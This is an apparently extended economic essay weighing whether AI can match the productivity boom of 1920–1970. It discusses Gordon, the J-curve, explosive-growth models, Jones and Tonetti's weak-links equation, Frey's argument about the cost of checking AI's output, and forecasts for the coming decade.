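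Revisions add further uncertainty. The March release from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) raised productivity growth since 2019 from 2.0 to 2.2 per cent, largely because people had worked fewer hours than the Bureau first estimated. By August the rate was 2.1 per cent. Changes of this size hardly affect the bet, but they matter to anyone looking for an AI effect of a few tenths of a percentage point.

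Even a lasting improvement might have causes other than AI. The Decoder raised the possibility that output grew because of the construction of AI infrastructure rather than its use. Building a data centre adds to GDP whether or not the software it runs makes anyone more productive. Weak hiring also matters. In Marketplace's *What continued productivity growth might say about this economy* (2026), Matthew Martin of Oxford Economics connected the strong figures to slow growth in the labour force and in total hours worked. Slow growth in hours helps account for the rise in output per hour, but it does not explain why output kept growing. AI could be part of the explanation if firms are using it instead of hiring, but this cannot be distinguished in the totals from other ways of managing with fewer people.

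Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, wrote in February that "AI is everywhere except in the incoming macroeconomic data", adapting a 1987 remark about computers by the economist Robert Solow. McAfee reports that Daniel Rock, one of the economists behind the J-curve, thinks the figures probably already reflect the machine learning of the 2010s, but that generative AI is too young to affect the whole economy's productivity. If Rock is right, the figures so far are not evidence for or against productivity gains from systems like ChatGPT.

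Productivity growth is also spread across industries differently than it was with electricity. The surge of the 1920s was strongest in factories, but since 2019 manufacturing productivity has grown by only 0.5 per cent a year, and in the third quarter of 2026 it rose at an annual rate of 0.3 per cent. AI has so far been mainly a tool for office work, so weak factory figures do not count heavily against it, though they mean that a large part of the economy has yet to contribute.

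Workers have seen little of the gain. Hourly pay after inflation fell by 0.1 per cent in the year to the second quarter of 2026, and workers' share of output was 52.9 per cent, the lowest since the series began in 1947. In the special century, ordinary households could buy bathrooms and refrigerators because much of the productivity growth reached them as income. The same growth rate could change the ordinary house, on which the standard is based, much less if most of the money went elsewhere.

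### Could the slowdown be a measurement error?

If official statistics increasingly miss the value of new technology, the slowdown after 1970 may be partly a measurement error, and the statistics may miss AI's contribution too. Smartphones, for example, replaced cameras, maps and music players, and many of their services are free.

One of Gordon's answers concerns timing. Growth fell by 1.11 percentage points after 1970, rose by 0.88 after 1996 and fell by 1.45 after 2006. Measurement error could explain this only if the statistics had become worse, then better, then worse again by those amounts, even though the methods stayed much the same. This is a strong objection to the claim that measurement error explains the whole slowdown, but a weaker one to the claim that it explains part of it.

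Gordon relies on other economists for the size of the error. David Byrne and colleagues corrected the prices of computers and communications equipment, which official indexes overstate, and found that this made the slowdown in business productivity after 2004 about 0.3 points a year larger. The correction adds more to growth before 2004, when America made more of this equipment at home. Syverson surveyed attempts to value free internet services. Most of the estimates would offset less than 0.1 points of the slowdown, but one approach that Gordon considers plausible would offset 0.6. Byrne's correction cancels 0.3 of that, so the missing value accounts for about 0.3 points of the 1.45-point slowdown.

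These calculations stop in 2016. The estimated consumer surplus from generative AI, $172 billion a year in March 2026, is roughly half a per cent of American GDP. Counting all of it as growth in a single year would raise that year's rate by about half a percentage point, whereas the special century's lead was more than a full point and lasted fifty years.

Neither corrected prices nor estimates for free services account for the unmeasured investment behind the J-curve. In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that counting the investment associated with computers and software would have made American TFP 15.9 per cent higher at the end of 2017. That difference built up over decades, so it changes growth in any single decade much less. If companies are now putting a comparable effort into reorganising around AI, current figures understate what they are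 achieving, and the return should appear in the figures for the 2030s.

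## Whether AI can match the Great Inventions

Productivity figures for the 2030s are years away, so for now a forecast depends on how much of the economy AI can change. Gordon thinks it can change too little to match the Great Inventions, which, he wrote in the 2018 paper, "affected every aspect of life for businesses and consumers". Computers transformed offices but did much less for construction, mining, transport, education and health care, and he expects AI to be narrow in the same way. He makes a similar case in the 2016 book's chapter on future innovation.

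Gordon quantified this view in slides from February 2024. He counted 27 per cent of American workers in creative services, and estimated that AI would affect about 25 per cent of all workers and do little for the rest. In March 2025 he told Marketplace that recent inventions were minor compared with trucks replacing horses and aeroplanes replacing trains. He added that he would be happy for the economy if AI surprised him.

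The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* cites a tracker's estimate that 41 per cent of American workers used generative AI in their jobs in late 2025, up ten percentage points from a year earlier. But only about 13 per cent of working-age adults used it every day, so whether Gordon's 25 per cent looks too low or too high depends on whether being affected means any use at work or daily use. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found that most firms still used AI little or not at all, and judged its effects on jobs and productivity to be small so far.

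### Gordon's expectations and the record

In the 2018 paper, Gordon considered 3-D printing, driverless vehicles, robots and AI over 25 years, until about 2043, and expected their effects to be "gradual and evolutionary, not sudden and revolutionary". About a third of that period has passed, so most of his expectations cannot have failed yet, though some look more accurate so far than others.

Gordon wrote that driverless vehicles were not ready to replace taxi or truck drivers, because they could not cope with snow, unmarked rural roads or a police officer waving them into the wrong lane. He thought long-distance truckers would probably be the first to lose their jobs. Taxis led the way instead, and by late 2026 people in several American cities could hail one with nobody at the wheel. The technology has still taken a long time. In the slides for a talk, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026),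 the Stanford economist Charles Jones points out that more than 20 years have passed since DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, organised its 2005 desert race for robot cars.

Gordon also described a game he called "find the robot", in which he looked for robots in shops, restaurants, hotels and hospitals and never found one. A player in 2026 would sometimes find one, because some restaurants use wheeled robots to carry plates and some supermarkets use robots to scrub floors. These machines each do one task and leave most of the staff's work unchanged. Gordon also doubted that robots would be getting off trucks to deliver parcels within two decades, a period that ends in 2038, and so far he has been right.

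Gordon has been right about jobs in medical diagnosis. He wrote that computers were becoming skilled at reading scans but were mostly working alongside radiologists. Two years earlier, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had advised hospitals to stop training radiologists. Jones notes that there are now more radiologists, and that they earn more, because their job involves more than reading scans.

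Programming is the largest gap in the 2018 paper. Gordon's examples of AI at work were customer service, legal searches, translation and Amazon's book recommendations, and he did not discuss software that writes software. Jones reports that Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025, did better than any human on the company's two-hour coding exam, and newer models are stronger. Gordon argued that AI was "nothing new" and had been replacing workers for two decades without a revolution. That was a fair description of recommendation software, but it is weak evidence about systems that can do a programmer's work.

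### If AI speeds up invention

Gordon's count of workers would matter less if the affected workers included scientists and engineers. They are a small part of the workforce, but long-run growth depends heavily on their ideas. AI could therefore match the Great Inventions by helping people invent the next ones, even if kitchens and building sites stayed the same for years.

Mokyr bases his optimism on the argument that science advances when its instruments improve, as astronomy did with the telescope and biology with the microscope, and that better science then makes better instruments possible. On this view, AI is a new scientific instrument, useful in almost every field. The National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025) explains that a tool that makes office work cheaper raises the level of productivity once, whereas a tool that speeds up discovery can raise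 its growth rate.

Gordon replies that more invention has not recently brought more growth. The number of patents issued in the United States rose by 27.9 per cent between 2006 and 2016, faster than in earlier decades, while productivity growth slumped. He cites Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who concluded that ideas are getting harder to find. Keeping up the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, for example, takes about 15 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s.

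If each new idea takes more research than the last, that is a good reason to doubt that more patents will bring a boom, but it also shows why automated researchers could matter so much. Growth would then depend on how fast the supply of researchers can increase. People take decades to raise and train, while a company can copy an AI system as fast as it can buy computers.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones describe a feedback loop in which AI produces ideas, the ideas raise output, and some of the extra output pays for more AI. Under some conditions, growth then accelerates without limit. But they found that a few research steps that machines cannot do may be enough to prevent this, because growth is then limited by "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

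*Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu (2023), reviews the case for such an acceleration. It defines explosive growth as an increase in gross world product, the world's total output, of more than 30 per cent in a year. Its main argument is that AI could produce increasing returns to scale. Today a country that doubles its machines but not its people gets less than twice the output. If AI can do the work of people, investment can double both machines and workers, which by itself would roughly double output. Research would also improve, so output would more than double, and each further doubling would take less time than the one before.

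In their model this happens if λ/φ + β is greater than 1. β measures how strongly output responds to more machines and AI workers, and equals 1 if doubling them doubles output. The ratio λ/φ measures how much research effort raises productivity as ideas get harder to find. Erdil and Besiroglu take a value of 0.32 for this ratio from Bloom and colleagues, so β only needs to exceed 0.68. They therefore arrive at explosive growth even though they accept the evidence behind Gordon's pessimism.

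They also calculate that explosive growth could occur without any new ideas if AI workers were cheap enough. They put the cost of hardware equivalent to one worker at about $15,000, based on estimates of the brain's computing power and the price of computer chips. At that price, an economy that invested a fifth of its output could expand its digital workforce fast enough to grow by 30 per cent a year. The calculation assumes that software is as efficient as the brain and that AI is as productive as the average American worker, including in jobs such as plumbing and nursing.

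Erdil and Besiroglu weigh nine objections, including regulation, shortages of energy and land, and people's preference for human service. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100 at about even. This is a much weaker claim than AI companies' forecasts. Moll and Imas (2026) report in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said AI could push growth to roughly 10 to 15 per cent a year.

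American GDP grew by 3.7 per cent a year from 1920 to 1970, and by the end of that period it was about 6.2 times as large. At 10 per cent a year the same increase would take 19 years, and at 15 per cent it would take 13. If Amodei is right, AI will far exceed the standard of the Great Inventions. But he runs Anthropic, whose value depends on such expectations, and Moll and Imas note that the company's own economic model reaches double-digit growth only in its "extreme" scenario.

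### Weak links

Computing power has already improved on the scale that AI optimists describe. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes Jones as saying that a desktop computer today has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s. Over that period, the American economy kept growing at about 2 per cent a year.

Jones and his Stanford colleague Christopher Tonetti explain this with weak links, the tasks that stay slow while others speed up. The National Bureau of Economic Research published their paper, Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future AI*, in November. In its simplest form, their equation for total output Y is:

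Y = (Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + Y₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …)^(σ/(σ−1))

Y₁, Y₂ and so on are the amounts of each task the economy completes. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Jones and Tonetti set σ below 1, which makes every task essential. For example, a hospital with unlimited capacity to read scans would still need someone to perform surgery.

If σ is 0.5, the equation reduces to 1/Y = 1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂ + …. As the output of one task grows without limit, its term falls to zero, but the other terms keep total output finite.

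Suppose that σ is 0.5 and that AI can supply unlimited amounts of the work that makes up a quarter of all costs. The quarter is based on Gordon's estimate of the share of workers AI will affect.

- Before AI, 1/Y = 0.75 + 0.25 = 1.
- If the freed workers stay idle, the second term vanishes and 1/Y = 0.75. Output rises by a factor of 1.33.
- If they move to the remaining tasks and do them as well as the people already there, those tasks get a third more labour. Then 1/Y = 0.75 ÷ 1.33 = 0.5625, and output rises by a factor of 1.78.

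Because growth was fast from 1920 to 1970, output per hour ended up 1.71 times as high as it would have been at the later trend rate. AI could match that gain while affecting only a quarter of work, provided that displaced workers found equally useful jobs, so Gordon's figure of 25 per cent does not by itself show that AI will fall short.

The result is sensitive to the assumptions. If the displaced workers were half as productive in their new jobs, the factor would be 1.56. With σ at 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer, it would be 1.51 even if they were fully productive, and AI would have to take over about 31 per cent of work to reach 1.71. In this model, large gains come from extending AI to new tasks, and making it ever better at the same tasks adds little. If productivity in the quarter of work that AI takes over rose tenfold instead of without limit, output with the displaced workers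 idle would rise by a factor of 1.29, almost as much as the 1.33 above.

The gain also happens only once. A factor of 1.78 would add about 1.2 per cent a year to growth if spread over fifty years, and nearly 6 per cent a year if spread over ten.

### The simulated future

Jones and Tonetti apply the same reasoning to actual shares of the economy in a March 2026 draft. Software accounts for about 2 per cent of American GDP, so limitless software would raise GDP by at most about 2 per cent if σ is 0.5 or lower. Cognitive work that could be done remotely accounts for about a third of GDP, and a limitless supply of it would raise GDP by less than a fifth if σ is 0.3. Both calculations leave out what the freed workers could produce in other jobs and any new ideas the AI might produce.

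Jones and Tonetti run the full model, which includes both automation and ideas, in a slow and a fast version. In the slow version, automation continues as it has in American business since 1950. In the fast version, machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry. Jones's slides of May 2026 contain revised results.

| Growth in income per person, per year | March draft | May slides |
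|---|---|---|
| Slow version, about 2075 | 2.5% | 2.6% |
| Fast version, 2030 | 6.1% | 7.3% |
| Fast version, 2040 | 9.6% | 13.0% |

American output per person grew by 2.46 per cent a year from 1920 to 1970, according to Gordon's 2018 paper. In the slow version, growth would return to that rate only in about 2075, and people in 2060 would be just 13 to 15 per cent richer than if growth had stayed at 2 per cent. In the fast version, growth would almost at once exceed that of the best half-century in American history. In the March draft, income even becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Infinite income is a sign that the equations no longer describe a real economy.

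The fast version does not fit the present well, because its growth starts above 4 per cent a year, about twice what the United States has achieved this decade. The slow version is weak because Jones and Tonetti relied on ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to find out which tasks machines had taken over in the past, a step they themselves call "heroic". They estimate that machines in private business have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If ChatGPT overstated the speed of automation by a factor of two, that minimum falls to 0.1 points. The general idea of weak links is much better supported than any of the dates.

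Optimists mostly accept the equation but dispute how long the weak links will last. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes much of the disagreement to how seriously each side takes these bottlenecks. The blogger Bayesian Investor, replying to Jones in *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), expects growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040. The blogger thinks AI will automate human work much sooner than Jones expects, leaving things like energy as the remaining weak links.

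This is the most important disagreement, and past automation cannot settle it because earlier machines each took over only a few tasks, and people had to design new machines for the next few. An AI that could learn most jobs would take over tasks faster than any earlier technology. Driverless cars are a reason for caution, since it took two decades to automate a single job that most adults can do.

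Jones expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020, but he doubts the change will be fast. In the working paper with the same title as his slides, he writes that growth will accelerate only after the vast majority of weak links have gone. According to *AI与我们的经济未来* (Jones, 2026), the Chinese translation of a journal article, the AI company Anthropic approached him after he had finished the article, and he has worked there on leave from Stanford since 30 June.

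### Checking the work

The economist Carl Benedikt Frey argues that AI creates a weak link of its own, the need to check its work. In 2013 he and Michael Osborne published a study that Gordon read as predicting the loss of 47 per cent of American jobs within 20 years, and Gordon ridiculed it in a 2018 paper. Frey now doubts that AI will match even the productivity boom of the late 1990s. In *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution* (Social Europe, 2026), he argues that AI can produce plausible work that is wrong, whereas a spreadsheet does not invent arithmetic. Wherever somebody is accountable for the result, a person who knows the subject has to check it, so the gain is the time saved on the draft minus the time spent checking.

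Frey contrasts two studies. In one, an AI assistant raised the productivity of customer support staff, whose work was standardised and easy to judge, by about 14 per cent on average. In the other, experienced programmers working on their own projects became about 19 per cent slower with AI because they spent so much time prompting, waiting and correcting. Frey also worries that firms will hire fewer junior lawyers and analysts, and later lack people who can check the machines' work.

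The argument is convincing for law and medicine, where mistakes are damaging and hard to spot. It is weaker for programming than Frey's example suggests, because the trial used tools from early 2025 and coding agents have improved greatly since. Computers can also do some of the checking, such as running tests on new code or verifying a mathematical proof line by line. Frey's bottleneck will probably last longest for work that can be judged only after it has been tried, such as a business strategy or a course of treatment.

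### Forecasts for the next decade or so

Economists' estimates of AI's near-term effect on productivity differ widely, even when they use the same method. Daron Acemoglu of MIT estimates that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth over the next decade, while Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel estimate 0.7 points. Both estimates start from the share of work that AI will affect and the saving on that work, but they use different numbers for these inputs, as the MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* explains.

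Higher TFP also encourages investment, which raises output per hour further. With capital earning about a third of income, an extra 0.7 points of TFP growth would eventually add about 1.05 points to labour productivity growth. That is close to the 1.1 points by which growth in 1920–70 exceeded growth in the decades that followed. Goldman Sachs is more optimistic, forecasting that AI could raise American productivity by 15 per cent over ten years once firms have widely adopted it, or about 1.4 per cent a year. Under both forecasts, AI could match the pace of the Great Inventions for about a decade, whereas the Great Inventions sustained it for five.

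Moll and Imas go higher again, although they are arguing against the optimists. They describe themselves as extremely bullish on AI's abilities, but regard growth above 10 per cent in the next 10 to 15 years as extremely unlikely. Standard growth theory permits it, they say, only if five things all happen:

- Automation spreads quickly through the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on what machines make, instead of shifting to goods and services that still need human work or scarce materials.
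- Somebody can afford to buy the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks do not destroy much of the value.
- AI automates research, so that technology itself improves explosively.

The condition about spending most directly explains why spectacular technology can produce ordinary growth. As farming became more productive, food became cheap and farming shrank as a share of the economy, so further improvements now add little to GDP. If AI makes legal advice or software almost free, people will spend more of their money on things like housing and nursing, and growth will depend more on how fast those improve.

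Moll and Imas suggest 4 to 5 per cent a year as a more reasonable baseline. They stress that the uncertainty is enormous and do not derive the figure from a model, so it is closer to an informed guess than an estimate. It is still remarkably high for sceptics. At 4.5 per cent a year GDP would almost double in 15 years, whereas at the 1920–70 rate it would grow by about 73 per cent. Moll and Imas have also made a much safer bet, which they win if American GDP per person grows by less than 15 per cent in every year through 2033.
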